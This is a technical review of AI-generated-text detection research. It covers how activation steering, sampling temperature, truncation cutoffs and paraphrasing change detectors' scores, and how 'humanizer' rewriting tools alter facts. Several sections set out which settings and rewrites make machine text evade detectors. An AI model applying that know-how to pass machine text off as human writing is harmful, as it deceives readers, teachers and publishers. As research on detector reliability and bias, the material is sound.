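Part of the tuned style corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text. A direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers that can be present more or less strongly. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand and colleagues identified a direction that separates a tuned model's activations from its base model's, then measured how suppressing it affected detection.

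Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of 11 tuned models. When the researchers suppressed random directions in four models, the rate fell by at most 1.6 points. The table includes the models where the effect was weak.

| Tuned model | Change in Pangram's detection rate (points) | Change in Binoculars' detection rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | −98.0 | −20.8 |
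| Qwen2.5-32B | −95.6 | −58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −73.2 | −26.4 |
| Mistral-7B | −36.4 | −42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −9.8 | −3.8 |
| Tulu-3-8B | −6.0 | +8.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | −5.8 | +12.2 |

The detection rates of Pangram and Binoculars did not change together, and for Tulu and OLMo one rose while the other fell. This suggests that the detectors use partly different cues. The sizes of the drops are harder to compare, because the researchers selected the direction by its effect on Pangram, and because Binoculars may have flagged fewer texts to begin with.

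Tulu-3-8B and the tuned Llama-3.1-8B share a base model but were tuned differently, so the failure on Tulu probably has more to do with its tuning than with its pretraining. Suppressing the direction also made the text somewhat less fluent and relevant, so the direction is not purely stylistic. Anand and colleagues caution that other parts of the style may be spread across the model.

### The argument that typicality dominates

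Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that trained detectors depend on predictability more than their design suggests. On this view, a pretrained language model already orders texts by how typical they are, and detector training mostly stretches that scale. Smirnov splits a text's vector into two parts:

h = s × d + r

Here d is the typicality direction, s is the text's position along d, and r is everything else. Smirnov claims that s helps a detector recognise text from models it has never seen, while what training adds in r helps mainly with text from models it saw in training.

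In one test, a simple classifier used vectors from a language model that had not been trained for detection. Its AUROC on unfamiliar models was 0.752, compared with 0.831 for a fully trained detector, so it achieved 76% of the trained detector's advantage over guessing. In another test, Smirnov compared human and machine texts with the same typicality. The trained detector's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on unfamiliar models but stayed at 0.99 on familiar material. The detector had clearly learned much besides typicality, but little of it carried over to new models.

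Typicality in this sense differs from surprisal under a separate scoring model. When Smirnov matched texts on that surprisal instead, AUROC on unfamiliar models fell only to 0.83. It is somewhat unclear, then, what the direction represents. It lies close to the direction between average machine text and average human text (cosine similarity about 0.79, where 1 means identical), so matching texts along it might remove much of the difference between human and machine writing, whether or not it represents typicality.

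An editing experiment gives better evidence that the detector's scores are linked to predictability. Correcting the grammar of second-language essays raised the detector's estimated probability of machine writing by 0.15 to 0.21, while the same kind of edit barely changed the scores of news articles that were already clean.

If typicality is the cue that carries over to new models, a detector that relies on it will also flag typical human writing. Smirnov's detector, built on a small language model called ELECTRA, flagged 70% of formal essays by native speakers at its default threshold. To catch 90% of the text from unfamiliar models, it had to flag 69% of formal human writing from outside its training sources. Within a familiar domain, the false positive rate was much lower, at 13%. Smirnov tried training penalties, thresholds and combinations of detectors, but none removed these errors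 while preserving detection of text from unfamiliar models.

### How accurate are current detectors?

Commercial detectors do much better than those results might suggest. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an old RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from each of four language models. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across six genres, from résumés to restaurant reviews. For missed machine text, the range covers the four models as well as the genres.

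| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Machine text missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2.0% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7.0% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors work, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the test passages themselves. Pangram's best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, and an ordinary user would have no way of knowing which to use. They also compared the detectors under fixed caps on the false positive rate, and only Pangram could meet a 0.5% cap without losing much of its ability to catch machine text.

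In a 2026 test, the research organisation Epoch AI used each detector's default verdict. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from plain prompts and 297 more imitating those authors.

| Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
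| Human text wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plainly prompted text missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Style imitation missed, all genres | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Style imitation missed, scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

With no errors in 495 passages, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or higher because each author supplied five passages, which aren't independent samples. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes labeled an imitation "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting those labels as detections would lower the overall miss rate to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

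According to Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much surprisal varies within a text, while Pangram is a classifier that doesn't use perplexity. Yet both missed about a quarter of the imitations of scientific writing and only 1% to 2% of the imitations of fiction. Imitation seems to weaken the cues that both detectors use. Scientific writing may be the hardest to detect because its conventions leave less room for a chatbot's usual habits. The results also varied by model, with Pangram missing 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations but only 4 of Claude's.

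The results on plainly prompted text are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Smirnov's claim. Pangram flagged none of the 165 human scientific passages and detected all 99 scientific passages generated with plain prompts. However, its developers may have trained it on text from the same or similar models, so these results don't show how well it would detect text from an unfamiliar model. Smirnov also found that training on labelled formal human writing can reduce the false positives, but this requires examples from every group of writers. Pangram's repeated training on its own false positives is a similar approach on a very large scale.

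### Why human writing can look machine-made

An ideal detector would compare two probabilities:

p(text | machine) ÷ p(text | human)

Plain surprisal roughly estimates how likely a machine is to write a text but ignores how likely a person is to write it. A conventional sentence in a formal report may be likely from either, so it is weak evidence, but a detector based only on surprisal counts it as strong evidence of a machine. In Smirnov's tests, log-rank scored a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one about 91% of the time. Binoculars did so 45% of the time and Fast-DetectGPT 33%, probably because both compare a text's surprisal with the surprisal expected in the same context.

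Second-language writers may use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which can also lower surprisal. In the experiment that Schnell recounts, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English-test essays, and 89 of the essays were flagged by at least one detector (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). The same detectors made few errors on essays by American eighth-graders.

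The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, so Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT change the wording. When it enriched the vocabulary of the second-language essays, the average share flagged as machine-generated fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. The samples were small, and most of the detectors used GPT-2.

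Richer vocabulary lowered scores in this experiment, while better grammar raised them in Smirnov's. The two results are compatible because unusual words make a text less predictable and correcting unusual errors makes it more predictable.

Newer commercial detectors have greatly reduced the problem on this kind of essay. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of the same 91 essays, none of 3,907 essays by school students learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 by undergraduates in Asia. Pangram's pool of human training texts included 165,000 by second-language writers. They also report that an updated version of GPTZero flagged 7.7% of the 91 essays. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Much of this evidence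 comes from companies testing their own products.

Open detectors still vary widely. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, before and after professional human editing. The table shows false positive rates on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 for three zero-shot detectors and three trained ones.

| Detector | Type | Original manuscript | After editing |
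| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-rank | zero-shot | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | trained | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | trained | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | trained | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The same edits made Fast-DetectGPT flag more manuscripts and MAGE flag fewer, which again suggests that some trained detectors depend on different features. The absolute rates are less informative, because Park and colleagues used each detector's ready-made threshold. Log-rank's 100% flag rate may mainly reflect a threshold unsuited to academic prose. The test included no texts known to be machine-written, so Binoculars' near-zero rate doesn't show that it would catch any at that threshold.

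Even a good detector can make many more errors on unfamiliar kinds of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an open Pangram model with a threshold set to flag 1% of human text on a benchmark. Among web pages used as human controls, the model flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. Some of those pages may contain machine text, so the true false positive rates could be lower. But unless machine text was far more common on the bilingual pages, the detector was much less reliable on them.

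## How do sampling settings change detectability?

The predictability of machine text depends on the model's probability distribution, which alignment tuning narrows, and on the rule for drawing tokens from it, which can change without retraining. A base model at a low temperature can write more predictable text than a tuned model at a high one, so a detector that measures surprisal is partly measuring the sampling settings.

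### How temperature changes surprisal and rank

A temperature of T turns each token's probability p into

new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

Suppose three plausible tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.19, and 10,000 implausible ones share the remaining 0.01, so each has a probability of one in a million. The table shows the effect of drawing tokens at three temperatures and scoring them with the model's original probabilities. As before, the Fast-DetectGPT value omits the division by the standard deviation.

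| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the likeliest token | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Combined probability of the implausible tokens | almost 0 | 1% | 11.5% |
| Average surprisal (bits) | 1.31 | 1.68 | 3.65 |
| Average log-rank (bits) | 0.39 | 0.72 | 1.94 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (bits per token) | +0.37 | 0 | −1.97 |

Raising the temperature has a much larger effect here than lowering it. Lowering it can reduce average surprisal only to 1 bit, the surprisal of the most likely token. Raising it makes tokens with a surprisal of 20 bits more likely. At T = 1.25, each of these has a probability of only about 11 in a million, but there are 10,000 of them, so their combined probability is about 11%.

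The positive value at T = 0.5 in the last row also helps explain why real machine text tends to score above zero on Fast-DetectGPT. Low temperatures and cutoffs favour likely tokens, which raises the score.

### Words that cutoffs make unreachable

Top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens altogether. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often people choose a token that such a cutoff would have removed:

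exclusion rate = human tokens outside the permitted set ÷ all human tokens

The experiments used five open base models and 5,261 human texts from novels, Wikipedia and news. The table gives averages over the models and kinds of text.

| Cutoff | Human tokens excluded |
| --- | --- |
| Top-k, k = 1 | 49.5% |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.9% |

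The paper's headline range of 8% to 18% comes from the three middle rows. A typical human token is the model's first or second choice, but the average rank is between 50 and 155, depending on the kind of text, because people occasionally pick a word that the model ranks much lower. These low-ranked words are mostly content words, such as nouns and verbs. In a separate test with GPT-2 models, a cutoff of k = 10 excluded 42% of the tokens in content words but only 12% of those in function words such as "the" and "of".

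Even a low exclusion rate matters over a whole passage. If each token in human text had an independent 8% chance of falling outside the permitted set, only about 1 in 4,000 human passages of 100 tokens would stay entirely within it. Real exclusions aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

Top-p at 0.9 removed about 8% of the probability on average, and the exclusion rate, or how often people used the removed tokens, was about 8% to 9%. This suggests that without the cutoff, the models would have chosen unlikely words about as often as people do. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution, though, that similar averages don't show that a model's individual probabilities are accurate.

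### Detection with two measurements

Garcés Arias and colleagues generated about 1.86 million texts with six open models and 59 settings to see how well such differences reveal machine text. They gave simple classifiers only each text's average log-likelihood under a separate scoring model and its lexical diversity, which falls when the text repeats sequences of two to four words. Three types of classifier had average AUROCs between 0.968 and 0.974.

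These averages somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each combination of model, kind of text and setting, so no classifier was tested on settings it hadn't been trained on. When a single classifier covered 53 settings for a model, the average AUROC was 0.950. Also, 41 of the 59 settings used beam search or contrastive search, which don't simply draw each token at random. Beam search, which looks for a highly probable text as a whole, was the easiest to detect, with an average of 0.997. The averages for temperature, top-k and top-p sampling were between 0.948 and 0.957.

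The classifiers generalized well to other models. A classifier trained only on text from GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, had an average AUROC of 0.949 on text from five newer models, compared with 0.950 for classifiers trained on those models' own text.

If cutoffs make text detectable by excluding words that people use, a sampler that excludes fewer of those words should produce less detectable text. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested this with probability-floor samplers, which keep every token whose probability is above a minimum and so allow more tokens when many continuations are plausible. The least restrictive floors excluded 4% to 5% of the tokens in human-written text, compared with 8.8% for top-p at 0.9 in the same analysis.

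The prediction held for Qwen2-7B, where settings that excluded fewer human tokens always gave a lower AUROC, by up to 0.14 or 0.16 depending on the classifier. Results were mixed for GPT2-XL, where one floor that excluded fewer human tokens than top-p lowered one classifier's AUROC by 0.105 but raised another's by 0.011. The exclusion of human tokens therefore explains only part of detectability. The researchers did not check the quality of the floor samplers' text.

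### Thirty-seven sampling configurations

Dubois and colleagues tested full detectors on text generated under 37 sampling configurations. For each of 2,000 human texts from the RAID benchmark, the base model Llama-3.2-3B wrote one counterpart per configuration. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT used that same model and its tuned version for scoring, which is close to ideal for both detectors.

The table shows some of the results by type of setting. Human text had an average perplexity of 14.3.

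| Settings | Perplexity | Binoculars AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature below 1 (three settings) | 2.6–11 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Top-p (the five strictest) | 2.7–10 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 |
| Top-k (six settings) | 5.0–74 | 0.64–0.99 | 0.76–0.92 |
| Repetition penalty (the five mildest) | 108–621 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.32–0.52 |
| Temperature above 1 (three settings) | 612–14,476 | 0.002–0.02 | 0.17–0.37 |

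Both detectors worked well when the machine text was less surprising than human text and failed when it was far more surprising. This overall pattern is clear, although average perplexity is a rough measure of surprise because a few very strange texts can dominate it.

Binoculars' correction for surprising contexts doesn't prevent this, because it depends on the scoring models' probabilities, not on the sampling rule that produced the text. If the rule favours tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, the text's surprisal can rise much faster than the correction.

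Dubois and colleagues argue that perplexity is not the best predictor of these failures. Across settings, its linear correlation with Binoculars' AUROC was −0.46, compared with −0.91 for the scoring model's average entropy over the text. But perplexity ranged from under 3 to over 14,000, and a linear correlation can understate a relationship over such a wide range. When they correlated ranks instead, the figures were −0.94 and −0.98, so perplexity predicts the order in which settings defeat the detector almost as well as entropy does.

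### Why a fixed threshold fails

An AUROC of 0.002 means that Binoculars rated the human text as more machine-like than the machine text in 99.8% of pairs. Unlike random guessing, it separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly, but in the wrong order.

In the small example, suppose human text averages 2.5 bits per token and a detector flags any text that averages below 2 bits. With long texts, the detector would catch machine text generated at T = 0.5 or T = 1 but miss text generated at T = 1.25, even though text at T = 1.25 is further from the human average than text at T = 1.

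Dubois and colleagues point out that Binoculars could use a second threshold to flag text that is *too* surprising. That threshold could also flag human writing, such as experimental poetry or drafts full of errors. To keep the total false positive rate at 1%, a detector might allow 0.5% at each end, but it would then miss more ordinary machine text. A second threshold also wouldn't help when human and machine scores overlap, as Fast-DetectGPT's did under a repetition penalty. If settings can move machine text from one side of the human average to the other, some intermediate setting can put it close to that average, where surprisal alone does little to distinguish it from human text.

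Trained detectors can learn to flag both extremes, but only from suitable examples. Dubois and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers on text from one setting at a time. Classifiers trained on text generated at temperatures above 1 were only 52% accurate on text generated at temperatures below 1, where guessing would give 50%. Training on a mixture of all the settings raised accuracy to at least 95% on each.

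That classifier's accuracy still fell to 72% on average when the researchers replaced the human test texts with news articles from another source. They also tried replacing the zero-shot detectors' main scoring model with an average of all 37 sampling distributions. This improved detection slightly on most settings, but the failures with repetition penalties and high temperatures remained.

### The cost in quality

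The settings that reversed Binoculars' scores also damaged the text. At high temperatures, the model made grammatical errors and switched languages. One measure of vocabulary estimates how many words a text runs before it becomes repetitive. It averaged 95 for human texts, 685 at the lowest temperature above 1, and over 15,000 at the highest, because unrelated words rarely repeat. At very low temperatures, the model instead repeated whole sentences. A reader would notice either problem without a detector.

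However, detection can weaken before text becomes nonsense. Binoculars' AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.92 for three of the settings whose vocabulary statistics came closest to those of human text. Dubois and colleagues describe text in this range as fluent and coherent, but they support this with examples, not reader ratings.

Detectability is a poor guide to a text's quality. Garcés Arias and colleagues compared 300 human quality ratings with their classifier's estimates of how likely each text was to be machine-written. The correlation was only 0.10, too weak to distinguish from chance. Beam search, the most detectable method, averaged 2.0 out of 5 for quality. Contrastive search, which included some of the least detectable settings, averaged 2.3, and human text averaged 3.3.

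### Do the results carry over to tuned models?

The exclusion rates and the results for the 37 configurations come from base models. Garcés Arias and colleagues also tested two tuned commercial models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, at their providers' default settings and measured AUROCs above 0.98. But they had no base versions to compare them with, so they could not tell how much tuning contributed.

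In principle, text from a tuned model should stay predictable over a wider range of temperatures. Suppose tuning changes the earlier example so that one token has a probability of 0.95, another has almost 0.05, and the 10,000 implausible tokens have a combined probability of 0.01%. At T = 1.25, their combined probability rises to about 0.4%, compared with 11.5% before tuning. Average surprisal under the tuned model rises from 0.29 to 0.54 bits, still far below the original model's 1.68 bits at T = 1.

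Yang and colleagues found some practical evidence for this when they measured accuracy on science and mathematics exam questions. The strict setting below combines a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.9, and the loose one uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

| Model | Accuracy, strict setting | Accuracy, loose setting | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
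| Llama-3-70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |

The conclusion that sampling settings barely affect tuned models holds for the larger model, but the smaller one still lost a fifth of its accuracy. Exam accuracy is also an indirect measure of detectability. A better test would generate text from matched base and tuned models at the same sampling settings and run it through the same detectors. Without such a test, it is unclear how much tuning protects a detector against unusual sampling.

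### Can sampling undo tuning?

Raising the temperature can restore the entropy a model lost in tuning without restoring its original distribution. In the three-token example from earlier, tuning with the reward on C changed the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.22, 0.13 and 0.65. At T = 2 they become 0.29, 0.22 and 0.49. The entropy is then 1.50 bits, almost the same as the base model's 1.49, but C is still the most likely token because temperature never changes the order of the probabilities. The implicit reward score also still reflects the tuning. It averages +0.23 bits per token on this text, down from +0.68 at T = 1 but well above the −0.61 of base text.

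Raising the temperature could better reverse the narrowing if raters' preference for typical text were its only cause. That preference acts like a low temperature on whole answers, so sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1 + α/β would cancel it exactly. But sampling software applies temperature to one token at a time, which isn't equivalent.

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in an OLMo model. At a temperature of about 1.9, the model's continuations matched the training data on an entropy-based measure of diversity. But fewer of them resembled real continuations, and an independent language model assigned them lower probability than the training data.

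Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, explain why such a mismatch is common. They distinguish precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible, from recall, the share of plausible text that the model can produce. In most positions, only a small part of the vocabulary is acceptable, so a high temperature mainly adds errors, which accumulate over the text. In the 10,000-token example, a 20-token passage has an 82% chance of containing no implausible tokens at T = 1, but only about 9% at T = 1.25. Recall may rise at first, as plausible but neglected options become more common, but it eventually falls because so few complete texts remain acceptable.

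Their experiments included tuned Llama 3.1 models on programming problems. They measured recall as the gain in the share of problems solved when a model had 100 attempts instead of one. As temperature increased, recall improved little or not at all before declining. Recall also barely rose before falling on story writing.

*The Alignment Tax* concludes that no sampling strategy can undo the loss of diversity from alignment tuning, but its tests don't support such a strong claim. The paper tested three alternatives to T = 1 on a tuned Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. All three were more restrictive than T = 1, so they could hardly have increased diversity.

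Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but they kept the sampling settings fixed and varied whether the Olmo 3 Think models reasoned before answering. Turning reasoning off made little difference to semantic diversity on most tasks, but increased it substantially on three summarisation tasks. On one of these, diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Summary quality also fell sharply, so some of the recovered diversity may have been mistakes.

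## How does paraphrasing change detectability?

Two sentences with the same meaning can differ in surprisal, because surprisal is calculated from the specific sequence of words. In the sentence "The weather today was cold and grey", the word "cold" had a probability of 1/16, or 4 bits of surprisal. Suppose "nippy" had a probability of 1/4,096, or 12 bits, and the other tokens kept theirs. Replacing "cold" with "nippy" would hardly change the meaning, but it would raise the average surprisal from 3 bits to 4 and the perplexity from 8 to 16. A paraphrase makes many such changes, so a detector that scores it largely measures the rewriter's habits.

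### Why the rewriter matters

If a rewriter replaces a fraction f of the tokens, then roughly

new average surprisal = (1 − f) × original average + f × rewriter's average

Suppose human text averages 3 bits per token, a tuned model's text averages 2, and the rewriter replaces 60% of the tokens.

| Original text | Rewriter | Before (bits) | After (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | tuned model | 2.0 | 2.0 |
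| Machine | writes like a person | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Human | tuned model | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The words the rewriter keeps also change in surprisal because they now follow different words, and the formula doesn't account for this. It still predicts that machine text should stay detectable when a tuned model rewrites it and become harder to detect when the rewriter writes more like a person. It also predicts that human text rewritten by a tuned model should fall somewhere in between.

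In the extreme case, the rewriter works only from the meaning and chooses every word itself. A human text and a machine text with the same meaning would then produce the same rewrites, and no detector could tell which of the two a given rewrite came from. A detector might still recognise the rewriter's style. Because the meaning survives, a provider could also search its logs for an earlier answer with similar content.

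### An early result

In the best-known demonstration, *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) ran DetectGPT on text from the base model GPT-2 XL. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 70.3% of the original texts but only 4.6% after another model had rewritten them heavily. Lighter rewriting had a smaller effect, as the formula suggests. By an automatic measure, about 94% of even the most heavily rewritten texts kept roughly their original meaning.

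DetectGPT is especially vulnerable to paraphrasing because a paraphrase resembles the altered versions of a text that DetectGPT generates for comparison. The paraphrasing model was also trained on human translations of novels, not chatbot answers.

Paraphrasing affected other detectors differently. The share of texts caught by the 2023 version of GPTZero fell from 13.9% to 1.2%, and the share caught by an OpenAI classifier fell from 21.6% to 14.8%. RankGen's share rose from 13.5% to 28.5%. Most of these detectors were weak to begin with, so the experiment is better evidence about DetectGPT than about detection in general.

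### When a tuned model rewrites machine text

Perrone and Romano had four tuned models, each with 3 to 9 billion parameters, write texts and then rewrite them. The models also rewrote human-written news articles, stories and web pages. The table shows the share of texts that three detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate. RADAR is a detector trained against a paraphrasing model.

| Detector | Direct model output | Model output, rewritten | Human text, rewritten |
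| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

Most of the machine text stayed detectable, as predicted, but both zero-shot detectors lost 10 to 13 points, whereas the formula predicts no loss. This may be because the researchers told the models to change the wording where they could, which pushes a model away from its first choice of words. The rewrites were also about a tenth shorter.

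A light rewrite can make machine text easier to detect. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, took 200 machine-written answers from each of two question-and-answer datasets, HC3 and ELI5. A small tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, first rewrote them lightly in a more informal style, then rewrote the results with instructions to remove typical chatbot patterns more aggressively. At each level, the researchers ran five detectors trained on HC3. The table gives the detectors' AUROC against the same 200 human answers per dataset.

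| Detector | HC3, original | HC3, light | HC3, heavy | ELI5, original | ELI5, light | ELI5, heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.879 | 0.953 | 0.995 | 0.899 |
| RoBERTa | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.970 | 0.876 |
| ELECTRA | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.857 | 0.954 | 0.985 | 0.897 |
| DistilBERT | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.857 | 0.946 | 0.952 | 0.871 |
| DeBERTa | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.900 | 0.525 | 0.594 | 0.589 |

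Light rewriting raised the AUROC in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was DistilBERT on HC3, where it fell from 0.990 to 0.951, although Baidya and colleagues write that light rewriting never lowered detectability. Heavy rewriting lowered the AUROC of four detectors by 0.03 to 0.13 on each dataset. It did not do so for DeBERTa, which was close to chance on ELI5 throughout.

Baidya and colleagues attribute the gain in detectability from light rewriting to the small model adding its own patterns to those already in the text. This is plausible, and it implies that a rewrite doesn't simply replace one set of statistics with another. When the same small model answered HC3 and ELI5 questions directly, the BERT detector's AUROC was 0.917 and 0.876, lower than for the model's light rewrites of other models' answers. The rewrites therefore probably kept some features of the original answers,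 such as the choice and order of points.

The benchmark's rewriting results don't cover zero-shot detectors or report detection rates at a strict false positive rate. They also don't measure whether the answers kept their meaning, which matters for a model this small.

### Human and machine editors compared

*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) is a better test of the prediction because human and machine editors worked on the same machine texts. Professional editors corrected facts and improved the style of 2,187 texts from ten tuned models. Two larger tuned models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, edited the same texts separately. The table shows the AUROC for separating each version from human answers to the same prompts.

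| Detector | Unedited | Edited by experts | Edited by GPT-4o | Edited by Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 0.839 | 0.612 | 0.782 | 0.799 |
| Average log-likelihood, Qwen2-7B | 0.878 | 0.780 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Average log-likelihood, GPT-2 XL | 0.697 | 0.566 | 0.612 | 0.589 |
| MAGE (trained) | 0.737 | 0.641 | 0.654 | 0.678 |

The Binoculars results support the prediction well. The experts changed about 70% of each text on average and Llama about 80%, yet the experts' edits hid the text's origin far better. Length can't explain the difference, because the models' edits averaged about 100 tokens, compared with 184 for the experts', which should have made the models' versions harder to detect.

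The other detectors show the same ordering of rewriters, but the gaps vary by detector and some are small. With GPT-2 XL as the scoring model, Llama's edits reduced the AUROC almost as much as the experts' did.

The effect of paraphrasing also depends on whether it is meant to evade detection. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing guided by a detector evaded even robust detectors, whereas plain paraphrasing could make text easier for Fast-DetectGPT to flag.

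### Human text that a model has polished

In Perrone and Romano's test, the detectors missed most of the human text that a tuned model had rewritten sentence by sentence. Binoculars caught only 15.1% of it. This fits the third row of the bit example, where the text moves towards the machine average without reaching it.

Perrone and Romano caution that the models rewrote human text more heavily than their own (0.60 versus 0.35, on a scale where 0 means unchanged). But if detectors respond to a tuned model's wording, heavier rewriting should have made the human text easier to detect, so it probably doesn't explain the low detection rate. The difference may still exaggerate the contrast between the two columns, since more of the machine text might have escaped detection if it had been rewritten more heavily.

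Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), in *PADBen*, also found that detectors recognise rewritten machine text better than rewritten human text, but they used very short texts, and many of their detectors did little better than guessing. In a separate experiment, they had a tuned model rewrite human texts ten times in a row. The distance in meaning from the originals grew from 0.085 after two rounds to 0.134 after ten, but the model's internal representation of the text changed less from round to round. Zha and colleagues take this to mean that repeated rewriting changes what a text says but preserves the model's way of writing.

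Whether a detector's score on polished human text is an error depends on how the study labels that text. Perrone and Romano label it as machine text, so a low score is a miss, while DetectRL labels it as human, so a high score is a false alarm. The table shows how well Liu and colleagues' implicit reward score separated machine text from human text after three kinds of rewriting.

| What happened to the human text | AUROC | Share of flags that were correct |
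| --- | --- | --- |
| A language model polished it | 0.854 | 77.8% |
| A paraphrasing model rewrote it | 0.944 | 93.0% |
| Translation into another language and back | 0.955 | 93.1% |

Polishing hurt detection much more than the other two. Liu and colleagues consider this intuitive, because a chat model makes the text more fluent and coherent, and the detector gives such text higher scores. Translation also changes many words, but not necessarily towards a chatbot's style.

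In both benchmarks, polished text therefore falls between ordinary human text and direct machine output, although they label it differently. A single threshold has to classify it as one or the other. A teacher who forbids any use of a chatbot and an editor who only wants to know whether a person wrote the original draft would need to classify the same score differently.

### What rewriting does to facts

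Companies sell tools that rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human. Wang and colleagues checked whether 11 of these tools preserved numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases. Of the 33 source texts in the October 2026 round of a public leaderboard, 20 contained at least one such detail. Each tool changed or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts.

The tools changed quoted phrases most often. None kept more than 4 of the 15 word for word, but nine of the 15 were terms, sample phrases or rhetorical questions rather than statements by a named person, so changing them matters less. The tools altered at least one number or name in 11% to 58% of the documents, and ten of the 11 tools did so in at least a fifth.

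An open model built for the same purpose did better on 90 passages based on texts from US federal agencies. It kept at least 97% of the numbers and almost 99% of the names. But it reworded 12 to 14 of the 18 quotations, depending on the model version, although it was instructed to leave them unchanged. Most of these were statements by named people, so the rewrites misquoted them.

A program did the checking, and only AI systems verified its accuracy. The second of two checks, on a sample of 20 pairs of texts, found that 84% of the changes the program flagged were real and that it caught 93% of the real changes. The program can miss a change in meaning. For example, one rewrite turned advice to rest for two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, but the program counted the number 2 as kept because it appeared elsewhere in the text.

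Altering more facts doesn't reliably help a tool evade detection. Across the 11 tools, the average probability of being human that seven commercial detectors assigned to the output ranged from 0.13 to 0.96. Tools that evaded detectors better tended to keep fewer details (rank correlation −0.46), but the 95% interval, −0.65 to 0.08, includes zero. The two least evasive tools still altered details in 45% and 55% of the documents.

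### The same rewrite can help one detector and hurt another

Wang and colleagues also tested detection on 92 passages of human-written agency prose. A tuned model wrote a version of each passage with the same content in an exaggerated chatbot style, and the open rewriting model then rewrote that version to make it look human. The table gives the AUROC for separating the human originals from each version. Jev is a general-purpose model that returns probabilities for the possible answers to a question, here whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

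| Detector | Chatbot-style version | After the second rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 |
| RADAR | 0.717 | 0.650 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.567 | 0.688 |
| Binoculars | 0.543 | 0.654 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 text | 0.435 | 0.661 |

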